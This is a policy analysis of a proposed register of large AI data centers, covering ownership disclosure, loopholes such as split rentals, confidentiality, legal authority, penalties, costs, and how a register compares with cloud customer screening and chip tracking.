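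Beneficial-owner disclosure, which the customer-screening proposal already contains, addresses hidden ownership. For a register, the proposal's test of 25 percent ownership or substantial control should also apply to parent companies, and both criteria are necessary. Suppose a developer owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 40 percent of the company that files. The developer's indirect share is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 percent, just under the threshold. But the developer controls the holding company and, through it, perhaps the largest block of votes in the filing company.

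A front company can sign the computing contract as well as own the facility. Each company in the chain should therefore have to declare whether it is acting for somebody else. A false declaration would be an offense in itself, which is easier to prove than a scheme to avoid registration.

This kind of disclosure covers people with no role in AI, such as passive investors in a property fund. Ownership shares also change with every funding round. Requiring an update only when control changes would spare companies most of the filings. A company listed on a stock exchange could give only its name.

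### Relabeling or converting a site

If a law covers only sites used mainly for AI, a company can easily describe its campus as a general cloud facility, and the description may even be defensible. A lighter rule for sites that only run finished models would also tempt operators to mislabel their sites, since they can often switch accelerators from running models to training them without changing the building. A register avoids both problems by counting accelerators regardless of their declared use. NERC's draft avoids mislabeling in a different way, by covering both cryptocurrency mines and AI sites, so a mine that becomes an AI site gains nothing from keeping its old label.

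Converting a cryptocurrency mine to AI costs much more than relabeling a facility, because a mine usually needs new cooling and a faster network before it can train models. But the company avoids the wait for a grid connection. The register will be wrong from the day the accelerators start running unless the law requires a change-of-use notice.

Timing matters most where a site has declared few or no accelerators. The earlier schedule gave operators 15 days to report new machines, but a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete almost two-thirds of a 10^26-operation run in that time. An operator converting a site to AI should therefore give notice before the machines start. The law should also measure growth from the last figure filed. If it measured each delivery separately, an operator could add 9,000 H100-equivalents at a time and never have to give notice.

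If companies had to file a notice for every 10,000 H100-equivalents they added, Google would file about 70 for the expansion that Epoch AI projects at its Omaha site. To avoid so many notices, the regulator could accept a dated expansion plan and require a notice only when the company departs from it.

### Building abroad

A register limited to domestic sites doesn't cover data centers that a company builds in other countries, and if one training run uses machines on two continents, the register shows only the domestic share. Moving abroad is expensive, though, because the company needs land, power and staff there. It may also need an export license for the chips, and it may have to report the site under foreign rules, since the EU's reporting duty starts at 500 kilowatts.

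A drafter can place the duty on domestic firms wherever their computing is located. The Commerce proposal covered American companies and their foreign branches. A branch is legally part of its parent, but a subsidiary formed under foreign law is a separate company, so a parent could have avoided the duty by placing a cluster in one. The clause should also cover foreign companies that domestic firms control, and large amounts of computing that domestic developers rent abroad.

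Entries for American companies' sites abroad would be weaker than domestic ones, because the regulator can't send inspectors and the host country's secrecy laws may forbid companies from answering some questions. Other governments may demand the same information about their own companies' sites in the United States. Foreign developers would still not have to report anything, which domestic developers would call unfair. A government can regulate some foreign developers if they offer their models in its market, as the EU's AI Act does, but it would then have to rely mostly on what those companies tell it.

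Scher and colleagues argue that a halt to AI development must extend to every country, because otherwise the work would continue wherever the halt did not apply. A register gives companies less reason to move abroad, since filing a form is a much smaller burden than stopping research. But if companies expect the government to use the register later to impose limits, some might choose a foreign site early, while the chips are still on order.

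### A general clause against avoidance

Specific clauses cover only the tricks their drafters thought of. Banking law adds a general clause against evasion. American banks must report large cash transactions, and a customer who splits a deposit to avoid the report commits an offense. Kryś and colleagues use "compute structuring" to mean splitting a training run in the same way.

A register law could forbid companies to divide or disguise a site to avoid filing. But that purpose would be hard to prove, because a company that splits a campus can usually cite a real shortage of electricity.

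A power to designate sites would be more useful. The regulator could declare that several sites count as one, or that an unlisted site must register, without proving why the company arranged them that way. The duty to register would begin with the decision, so the company would owe no penalty for failing to register earlier. But this power would create uncertainty for companies, and an agency could use it to harass a company it disliked. The law could limit the power to groups of sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents in total, require written reasons, and let the company appeal before it has to file.

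## Burdens, secrecy and legal authority

Each clause meant to stop companies from avoiding registration gives them more to file. The paperwork is a small expense for a business that can afford tens of thousands of accelerators. The company has more to lose if a rival reads its registry entry, or if the government later imposes new duties on every registered site.

### The Commerce Department's estimate

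The closest thing to an official estimate of the paperwork is in the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for cluster reports. In the Federal Register, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that all new respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year and that no more than 15 companies would exceed the thresholds. If all 15 reported every quarter, each would spend an average of about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours per filing. With only five companies, the average would be 250 hours per filing. The bureau did not explain how it reached the total.

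Those hours cover more than a register entry would need, because the bureau planned to ask about model weights, security and safety tests. The seven quarterly confirmations at the end would have added only about seven hours in total if each took an hour.

Omaar objected that the computing thresholds could burden open-source projects and hinder innovation. The bureau expected them to affect only "well-resourced technology companies", which was hard to dispute in 2024, when reaching the threshold took 100,000 H100s, more than a volunteer project would own. The objection gets stronger as chips improve. At 8-bit precision, about 5,700 Rubins reach the same threshold, and a research consortium might afford that many. A site register would still spare most such projects, because the operator of the machines files the main entry and a project that rents computing only has to be named.

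Companies also had reason to consider more than the hours that reporting would take. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) told the law firm's clients that the reports would let the bureau see activity that might justify further licensing controls on AI.

### When registration brings other duties

The grid scheme shows that registration can involve much more than paperwork. Under NERC's rules, which Henry and Quigley quote, the purpose of registration is to identify those "responsible for compliance with the FERC approved Reliability Standards". The expense comes from the standards that apply to a company once it is registered, since registering itself takes very little work.

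The August drafts would already make operators follow grid instructions. According to Steptoe, NERC's working group on large loads has recommended going further, with performance requirements that include "ride-through" and limits on ramp rates. Ride-through means a site keeps drawing power during a brief voltage dip instead of switching to its backup supply. A ramp-rate limit restricts how quickly a site's demand may rise or fall, which would affect AI training most. To comply, an owner might have to buy batteries or change how training jobs run.

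Once FERC approves a standard, either NERC or FERC can enforce it. Steptoe gives an example of a $17.5 million penalty for a severe case, but expects only minor penalties for low-risk violations. A good compliance program can cut a penalty by half or more, so companies have a reason to hire compliance staff before a violation occurs.

An AI register that only collects information would impose none of these costs. The law can keep the register to that role by limiting registrants' duties to filing, updating, answering questions and admitting inspectors, and by requiring new legislation for anything more. Some update rules require notice before new machines start running. For these, the law should state that the company may start the machines as soon as it has filed, so that a slow official cannot in effect turn the notice requirement into a permit requirement.

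Delaying a data center's opening would cost its owner far more than filing a registration. A site with 100 megawatts of IT capacity costs about $1.2 billion to build, at Epoch AI's figure of $12 million per megawatt. If the owner's cost of capital is 10 percent a year, each day the finished site stands idle costs about $330,000.

### What companies want to keep private

A landlord may not want rivals to know who its tenants are or when their leases end, because they could offer the tenants a better deal. An AI developer may not want competitors to learn how many accelerators it has, because they could then estimate how large its next model could be. Expansion plans are also sensitive, because landowners and equipment suppliers can charge more if they know that a company must have a site running by June.

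Publishing a large campus's address and approximate power tells competitors little, because outsiders can already estimate its power. But publishing the type of chip or who uses the compute would often reveal something new.

A central register would also be a target for attackers and foreign intelligence services. News From The States reported that members of Congress from Virginia had filed bills that included protections against attacks on data centers. Attackers can find a 200-megawatt campus without a register, but a complete one would also show them which campus holds the most computing, which developer depends on it and which fiber lines connect it to other sites.

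The Commerce Department recognized that the reports it collected would be "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store them. Yet its draft told companies to email their quarterly notices, including plans for the next six months. A register should instead use a secure portal and record every time an official opens an entry. It can also store the names of compute users in a separate database from the technical details, so that one stolen password does not expose both. It is safest not to collect electrical diagrams, because the regulator can ask the grid operator about a particular site when it needs to.

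### What communities and researchers want published

People who live near a proposed data center often cannot find out who is behind it, because developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman of Virginia introduced in October 2026, would make companies report whether a facility's owners have signed such agreements with public officials. It would also require them to disclose ownership, energy and water use, and costs that utilities could pass on to other customers (Edwards, 2026, *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water use*). The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, would collect and publish the information.

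Researchers also complain about how little operators disclose. *Information Is Power*, a paper by Maksimov for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites a 2024 study of thirteen major operators of AI data centers, which found that only Google published the electricity used by its AI hardware, and only Meta and Apple regularly separated their data centers' electricity use from the rest of the company's. Many companies treat such figures as proprietary. Estimates of the energy used by a single chatbot query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, partly because researchers have to guess what hardware is involved and how heavily it is used.

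Maksimov compares the situation to the 1973 oil embargo, when the government depended on figures that energy companies supplied voluntarily, and many people doubted that the shortage was real. Congress responded by creating agencies with the power to collect and publish energy data. The EIA's current survey of 196 data center operators is voluntary. The agency's administrator has said that a mandatory national survey will follow, but Maksimov notes that no rule or statute yet requires one.

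The precedent supports collecting data by law, but it less clearly supports publishing every entry. Public trust in energy statistics depends mainly on reliable totals. Maksimov, too, would let the EIA anonymize and aggregate company reports before releasing them.

Residents also want information that AI oversight doesn't need. *Clearinghouse*, a proposal from the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, calls for public state and federal websites covering every data center. Operators would report energy and water use every month, and would also disclose noise studies, tax incentives, hiring and wages. These are reasonable subjects for a local planning law, but if a legislature put them all in an AI register, companies would have to file monthly instead of confirming their entries once a year, and disputes over water data could delay entries about accelerators.

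### Public, confidential or divided

A fully public register would let outsiders find errors. Residents could report noise at night from a hall listed as unfinished, and researchers could compare the entries with satellite images. But companies would fight such a law harder and might leave the most sensitive fields blank, as some European operators apparently did over confidentiality concerns.

Operators would probably answer more fully if the register were confidential, but then only officials could check the answers, and the public could not tell whether officials were doing so. Publishing state totals would help somewhat, but a total can reveal a single operator's capacity. If a state has two registered sites with a total of 300,000 H100-equivalents, an operator that knows its own site has 120,000 can work out that its rival has 180,000. The regulator would have to withhold totals that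 cover only a few sites, which in some states would mean publishing nothing.

Dividing the register into a public core and restricted fields works better than either, because the fields differ so much in what they reveal. One possible division is:

| Field | Access | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Address, owner, operator and their parent companies | Public | Land records, permits and images reveal much of this already |
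| Planned or operating, and total power to the nearest 50 megawatts | Public | Outsiders can already estimate it |
| Compute user | Restricted for one year, then public | The name loses commercial value with time |
| Number and type of accelerators | Restricted, with national totals published | Competitors could estimate a developer's next model |
| Expansion plans and contract end dates | Restricted | Suppliers and rival landlords could exploit them |
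| Fast links to other sites | Restricted | An attacker could use them |

The delay for compute users is a compromise. The Texas tax list shows that immediate publication is possible, but companies on a compulsory register would get no tax break in return. The law should allow a longer delay where a company can show a specific danger, for instance because its customer is an intelligence agency.

A public core of the register would also limit what nondisclosure agreements can keep secret. By law, no contract should be able to stop a company or local official from releasing information that the register makes public.

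### The Defense Production Act

The choice between these models is partly legal, because the law that authorizes a register may also determine who can read it. The Commerce Department relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. An older order, Executive Order 13603, delegated this power to the department, which passed it on to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Revoking the 2023 order on AI did not affect this power, so a later administration could revive the reports without a new law, as long as the act remained in force.

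The act forbids publishing or disclosing information gathered this way unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. This rule suits the restricted fields but would be a poor basis for a public core, since the bureau could not publish even a site's address from its reports without such a finding from the president.

The register's purpose also has to fit the act. The act allows the government to gather information to administer it, which includes studying whether American industry can support the national defense. Its definition of national defense is broad and covers homeland security, so a survey of who owns large clusters fits easily. A permanent register that a civilian agency uses to check on AI developers would be easier to challenge in court.

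The act also expires unless Congress keeps renewing it. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. The power to demand information is not among the few permanent sections listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In September 2026 Congress moved the expiry date from September 30 to December 11 (Congressional Record, 2026). The 2025 lapse lasted longer than the 23 days in which 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations, so a new compute user could start and finish such a run during a similar lapse without anyone having a clear duty to report it.

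A pending bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the act to September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by August no senator had introduced a matching bill. The House bill would also bar the president from using information gathered under the act to obtain sensitive personal data, which could complicate efforts to trace the individuals behind a shell company.

### Why grid data may not be available for AI oversight

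NERC's registry has a permanent legal basis in section 215 of the Federal Power Act, on which FERC based its July 2026 order, but that section concerns the reliability of the high-voltage grid. NERC can ask about a site's expected use because the answer affects how the load behaves. It would have more trouble justifying a question about which company's model is running, unless that company controlled the power demand. An AI agency therefore can't simply ask NERC to add a field to the registry.

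The agency also cannot assume that it may read the information NERC and the grid planners already hold. NERC publishes the names on its registry, so anyone can compare that list with an AI register. But companies give grid planners technical files for simulations under confidentiality rules, and a 2015 law exempts critical electric infrastructure information from public-records requests.

If an operator suspects that an AI agency will read its answer about expected use, it may describe the load as vaguely as the rules permit. That would make the planners' simulations less accurate, and an inaccurate simulation can contribute to a blackout. Congress could authorize sharing only a few named fields, such as location, owner, operator and total load, and leave the simulation data with the engineers. The receiving agency should have to protect those fields as strictly as the collecting agency does.

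A dedicated statute would avoid most of these problems. It could name AI oversight as the register's purpose, specify which fields are public and authorize specific exchanges of information with grid and energy agencies. But passing a statute would take longer than starting a survey under existing law, so a government in a hurry might begin with a survey under the Defense Production Act and replace it with a statutory register later.

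### Penalties

American laws and bills range from fines that a large company would hardly notice to fines that could ruin a small one.

| Law or bill | What it punishes | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Failure to comply with a demand for information | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison |
| H.R. 7688 | The same | Fine rises to as much as $100,000 |
| Data Center Oversight Act | Missing, incomplete or misleading reports | Up to $1 million per day |
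| H.R. 6983 | Using too little clean power | Up to $100,000 per day |
| GRID Act | Breaking rules on data centers' power supply | At least $1 million per day |

The first penalty comes from Mayer Brown's account of the 2024 proposal. The clean-power fine is in a bill before the U.S. Congress, and the GRID Act fine comes from a summary on Congress.wiki, an unofficial guide to legislation. Neither of those two fines is for failing to disclose information, so they indicate little more than what legislators consider a serious sum.

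A fine deters a company only if it exceeds what the company gains by hiding, adjusted for the chance of getting caught:

minimum fine = gain from not filing ÷ probability of detection

If keeping a site secret is worth $5 million to a company and the regulator finds half of all hidden sites, the fine must be more than $10 million to deter the company from hiding it. The Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine is about a third of the 2025 price of one H100. Raising it to $100,000 would still leave it far too small, although the possibility of prison might still worry the executive who signs the form. A fine of $1 million per day would reach $10 million in ten days.

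That rate is too harsh for honest mistakes. An operator that left a field blank because its tenant had not replied could owe $30 million after a month. A register law should fine each company only for the part of the entry it is responsible for. It should also give companies time to correct incomplete filings, as the Commerce proposal did with its 14-day limit. The daily maximum can then apply to companies that knowingly file false entries or ignore repeated demands.

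### The cost of a register of 340 sites

No government has published a cost estimate for a register like this one. The rough calculation here assumes 340 registered sites, the number that NERC's 50-megawatt threshold might capture if each site averaged 200 megawatts. It also assumes that 1,000 smaller or ordinary data centers submit the short form.

The calculation assumes that the companies at each registered site together spend 80 hours a year on compliance: about 20 on the annual confirmation, 48 on six updates of eight hours each, and 12 on questions and inspections. It also assumes that an hour of an engineer's or lawyer's time costs $150, and that the regulator employs 40 people and makes 50 visits a year, 30 of them to sites chosen at random. All of these inputs are judgments, and readers can replace any they disagree with.

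| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full entries | 340 sites × 80 hours × $150 | $4.1 million |
| Short forms | 1,000 forms × 4 hours × $150 | $0.6 million |
| Regulator's staff | 40 people × $200,000 | $8.0 million |
| Secure systems and satellite images | Lump sum | $4.0 million |
| Inspections | 50 visits × $10,000 | $0.5 million |
| Total | | $17.2 million |

The total is about $50,000 a year per registered site, including $12,000 that the companies at the site spend on their own filing. The first year would cost about $2 million more if each first entry took an extra 40 hours. For a site that cost $1.2 billion to build, $50,000 is about 0.004 percent of the construction cost and less than the owner would lose from four hours of delay.

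The hours are the least certain input. The Commerce Department's figures imply 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies. If each site needed that many, the cost of full entries would rise to $17 million and the total to about $30 million. Without that increase, monthly reports taking eight hours each would add $4.9 million, more than doubling what companies spend on full entries.

Taxpayers would bear the regulator's $12.5 million cost unless the law imposed a fee. The AI Now Institute would charge each owner or operator. A flat fee of about $37,000 per site would recover the money, but a 50-megawatt site would pay as much as a site 20 times its size. Charging by capacity is fairer. The 340 sites would have 68,000 megawatts in total, so a fee of $184 per megawatt would cover the cost. A 50-megawatt site would pay $9,200 a year, and a 1,000-megawatt campus would pay $184,000.

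The estimate leaves out the harm from a leak, which could exceed all the other costs. If a rival used a stolen expansion plan to outbid a developer for a single power contract, the loss could exceed the register's annual budget. A regulator looking for savings should therefore collect fewer data fields before it cuts spending on security.

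## What a site register can and cannot take over from customer screening

A register that costs about $17 million a year could be cheaper or more expensive than customer screening, depending on how many companies have to screen. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its 2024 screening proposal would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The low figure is for 25 affected companies, roughly the number that sell cloud infrastructure directly in the United States. The high figure also covers all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though the bureau thought most of them did not resell cloud services.

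The cost of the screening proposal rises with the number of accounts, because a cloud company has to verify every foreign customer, even one that rents a single server to host a website. The cost of a register rises with the number of large sites. Most cloud customers would never have to deal with the register, which protects their privacy and saves them paperwork.

A register is an alternative to screening only if it gives the government the same information. Depending on the kind of computing, it gives either much more information than screening or almost none.

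### Five cases under both rules

This section compares the 2024 screening proposal, as if it were in force, with the register designed in the earlier sections. A site needs a full entry in the register once it has 100,000 H100-equivalents, and the entry names every compute user with at least 10,000. All the sites in the table are above the 100,000 threshold.

| Case | What screening reveals, when and to whom | What the register reveals, when and to whom |
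|---|---|---|
| An American lab trains on its own campus | Nothing | The site, its capacity and the lab's name, to the regulator, before the machines start |
| An American lab is the sole tenant of a leased campus | At most that the tenant is American, to the landlord, and only if the landlord supplies the servers | The owner, operator and lab, and the end date of the lease, to the regulator, before the machines start |
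| A foreign company rents 5,000 accelerators for two months in a huge shared site | Its identity and beneficial owners, to the cloud company, before the account opens | With H100s, nothing about the company; with Rubins, its name, to the regulator, before the rental starts |
| A foreign customer rents 20,000 H100-equivalents through a foreign reseller | The customer's identity, to the reseller, before the account opens | The names of the reseller and the customer, to the regulator, before the rental starts, if the reseller files |
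| A foreign company rents 25,000 H100-equivalents from each of four cloud companies | Its identity, to each cloud company separately, before each account opens | Its name at each site and its total of 100,000, to the regulator, before each rental starts |

At the two campuses, the register would take over nothing from customer screening, because screening would reveal almost nothing about either lab. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue for a broader kind of screening that would cover such campuses. They would count a company's internal computing as a service it provides to itself, so a lab could not avoid screening by saying it had no cloud provider. But they acknowledge that if the developer and the provider are the same company, or close partners, both have a reason to report falsely. Their remedies include whistleblower programs and direct inspections,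 and a register would give inspectors the addresses they need.

Whether the cloud company must name the customer in the two-month rental can depend on the type of chip. At half their peak 16-bit speed, 5,000 H100s would perform about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in that time. That is more than the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 but only about an eighth of the 10^26 in the 2023 order's requirement to report foreign customers' training runs. The customer would not have to be named in the register, because it would have only half the computing that requires naming. If it rented 5,000 Rubins instead, equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, the company would have to name it.

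Screening would identify this customer whichever chips it rented, but the government might never learn who it was. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, cloud companies would keep the identity records for two years after the customer closes or last uses the account. The Commerce Department would receive information about each company's procedures and an annual certification that includes how often the company had failed to verify a foreign customer, but not a list of customers. Investigators could request the records after a cyberattack, which suits the rule's original purpose. An official who wanted to know which foreign companies were renting thousands of accelerators at a given time would have to ask every cloud company.

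Screening handles resellers better than a register does. Under the screening rule, an American provider would have to end its relationship with a foreign reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller wasn't running the required checks. The register depends on each company in the chain to name the next one, and a foreign reseller could ignore an American regulator. A register law could copy the screening rule by letting cloud companies sell large blocks of computing only to resellers that agree to file. Even then, the register would leave out any customer below the naming limit, while the reseller's checks under screening would cover every foreign account.

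The register works better than customer screening when a company spreads its work over several clouds. If the company in the table trained a model with 10^26 operations, each cloud provider would see only a quarter of the run. Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate how fast each customer is computing, as well as the total computation, to catch customers who train part of a model with one provider and then move to the next. They also suggest a secure way for providers to share such data.

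They expect it to be difficult to evade the threshold by splitting a training run across providers, because each new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last. If the threshold is just above what today's models need, a developer would have to use more than ten providers to keep each share of the next model's training below it. With a threshold of 10^26 operations, that is true for a run of 10^27, but a developer that needs only 1.5 × 10^26 could stay below the threshold with two providers.

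A regulator with a register can add up the four declarations, but it would miss the company if each rental were below 10,000 H100-equivalents. The company could rent 9,000 from each of twelve cloud companies in the same building, for a total of 108,000. No seller would know about the other rentals, so the register would not name the customer. The earlier calculation that a company would need at least eleven sites to stay unnamed assumes that somebody at each site knows how much the company rents there in total. To fix this, the law could make sellers report much smaller rentals to the regulator, which would then decide which customers to name in the site's entry.

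### Short rentals, identities and uses

A register works well for large campuses because they take many months to build, so the paperwork can keep up with changes. Cloud rentals change much faster. Suppose a cloud company rents out a site with 1.4 million H100-equivalents in blocks of 5,000, each for two months. It would have 280 customers at a time and 1,680 new rentals a year, all of them below the naming limit. If the limit were low enough to include them, the company would have to report about 3,360 arrivals and departures a year from that one site, all of which its billing system already records.

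Identity is also harder to establish from a register, because an entry contains only the name a company declares. A screening program collects other evidence of who is behind an account, such as payment details and login addresses. Heim and colleagues warn that customers can fake much of this information, and that some websites already claim to use AI to make convincing identity documents. For the few customers who rent the most computing, they suggest copying the more thorough checks banks make on risky clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the client's owners.

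Members of Congress have also proposed a lighter approach, a bill that would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). That would cost little, but the department would learn only about customers whom a provider suspected and chose to report.

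Cloud companies also have better evidence of what the machines are doing. Their billing records, which customers can hardly alter, show which hardware a customer rented and for how long. Providers also measure power use and the traffic between machines for maintenance. Heim and colleagues cite a study in which software trained on a data set of more than 3,000 jobs could tell ten types of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy. In most such studies, however, the researchers ran the jobs themselves, and real customers' work varies more. Even at a 5 percent error rate, a provider with 1,000 large jobs would misclassify about 50, which may be too many if each error could lead to a report to the government.

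Neither a site register nor customer screening would normally reveal a customer's code or data, which cloud companies do not inspect. A provider's technical records are most trustworthy when the provider is independent of the customer. If a lab runs its own machines, the regulator would have to rely on what the lab reports or on an inspection.

### Tracking chips in place of buildings

An alternative to registering data centers is to track AI chips from the factory to their owners. Scher and Thiergart argue for this in an appendix titled "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers". They start from the risk that a government could split a training run among many sites of about 5,000 chips each. Some H100s are air-cooled, so these sites might have no unusual cooling equipment to reveal them. A government might also be able to use its own power sources. The United States, for example, has at least 100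 naval reactors, each with an electrical output of tens of megawatts or more.

They also argue that chips are closer than data centers are to what an AI agreement would regulate. Inspectors who enter a data center will be looking for accelerators, and most data centers have few or none. Some large ones run classified government networks, so a country may refuse to let foreign inspectors in. Chip production is much easier to watch, because fewer than 20 fabrication plants are needed to make the world's AI chips. Inspectors at those plants could count the chips before anyone could hide them.

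This argument is strong when applied to an agreement between rival governments. A chip register could reveal that 100,000 of a country's accelerators were missing from its declared sites, even if nobody knew where they were.

The main difficulty is the chips that manufacturers have already sold. Epoch AI could not trace millions of them to particular owners. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. Scher and Thiergart propose starting with declarations and inspections of existing data centers, then installing cameras to show that the chips stay there. That first count would amount to a site register. Untraced chips would matter less over time, though, as newer, much faster chips replaced the older ones.

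Someone also has to visit data centers to check the chip records against the actual machines. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that in May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The following month, the department's agents and Singapore law enforcement carried out on-site checks. Megaspeed also sells computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia. Tracking the chips would not reveal those customers, because a chip can be exactly where its owner says it is while someone in China uses it remotely.

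Chips that report their own location could reduce the need for visits. In the method Scher and Thiergart describe, a chip exchanges signed messages with servers in known places, and the servers time its replies. A signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond through optical fiber, so a four-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 400 kilometers away. A cheater can delay the reply but can't make the signal travel faster. The weak point is the secret key the chip signs with, because anyone who extracts it can answer from a machine elsewhere. The method also gives only a general area, so a regulator would still need the address.

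Baker and colleagues expect verification methods built into chips to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress, and say that owners may have to replace insecure chips. The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, that the company could implement the tracking the bill requires. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

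That bill might not lead to location technology at all. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism and lets the department choose which kind, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger with no legal experience, objects that an owner who knows when an audit is coming can move the chips first. The same objection would apply to a site register with predictable inspections. The passage Rehman quotes covers only chips sent to or transferred within a foreign country, so it would not help a regulator track chips on an American campus.

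Scher and Thiergart would monitor both chips and data centers under an international agreement, although their title suggests a more one-sided position. They think monitoring data centers alone may be enough for domestic rules.

### Three ways to use a register

A government that used the register alone would have a list of the country's largest computing sites and the main companies using them, without asking anything of ordinary cloud customers. The regulator could check much of the list against existing power records and would need no new technology. This approach suits a government that mainly wants to know which companies could train the most advanced models, or wants to be able to reach them quickly in an emergency. It would be a poor choice for a government worried about foreign hackers, who need far less computing and can rent it by the hour.

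A second design would add customer screening, but only at registered sites. Cloud companies there would verify every customer, American or foreign, that rents at least 1,000 H100-equivalents, and report the customer's name to the regulator. The regulator would give each customer one ID number so that it could add up rentals from different sellers. A company would need more than a hundred rentals to put together 100,000 H100-equivalents without appearing in any report.

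The work would be manageable. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that an average identity check would take 20 minutes, so checking the 1,680 rentals a year in the earlier example would take 560 hours. A thorough check on a large customer would take much longer.

This combination would best serve a government that wants to keep powerful computing away from particular companies or trace who misused it. Its weakness is that customers could move to sites just below the register's threshold. A company that wants 5,000 H100s for two months could easily rent them at a site with 50,000. The screening duty should therefore also cover cloud companies at every site large enough to file the short form. The November 2026 export rule already combines the two approaches abroad. ABC News reports that the data centers it covers must identify their end users.

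The register could also be linked to chip records. Sellers would report the serial numbers and buyer of each batch of accelerators, and operators would list the serial numbers installed at each site. The quarterly comparison of totals described earlier can show that, say, 50,000 chips are missing. Serial numbers would also show which batch they came from, and whether an operator had declared the same chips at two sites. Heim and colleagues similarly suggest using a chip registry and spot checks to test whether cloud companies have declared all their large clusters.

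The strongest reason to link the records is that they can point to an undeclared site, even one too small to recognize in a satellite image. That matters most to a government that expects companies to lie, whether it is enforcing export controls or has signed a treaty. The link would reveal nothing more about the foreign company renting 5,000 accelerators. It would also fail whenever an owner sold used chips without telling anyone. The law could prevent this by holding the last recorded owner responsible for the chips until it reports a sale.

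*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes combining a worldwide register of computing, records of each chip's owners, customer checks, and verification of chips' locations after sale. The aim is to be able to stop the largest training runs everywhere, which requires far more certainty than a domestic register does.

A government that isn't ready to match chip records could still require serial numbers in the register from the start. Operators can scan them while installing the machines, but collecting them later could mean going back through every rack.
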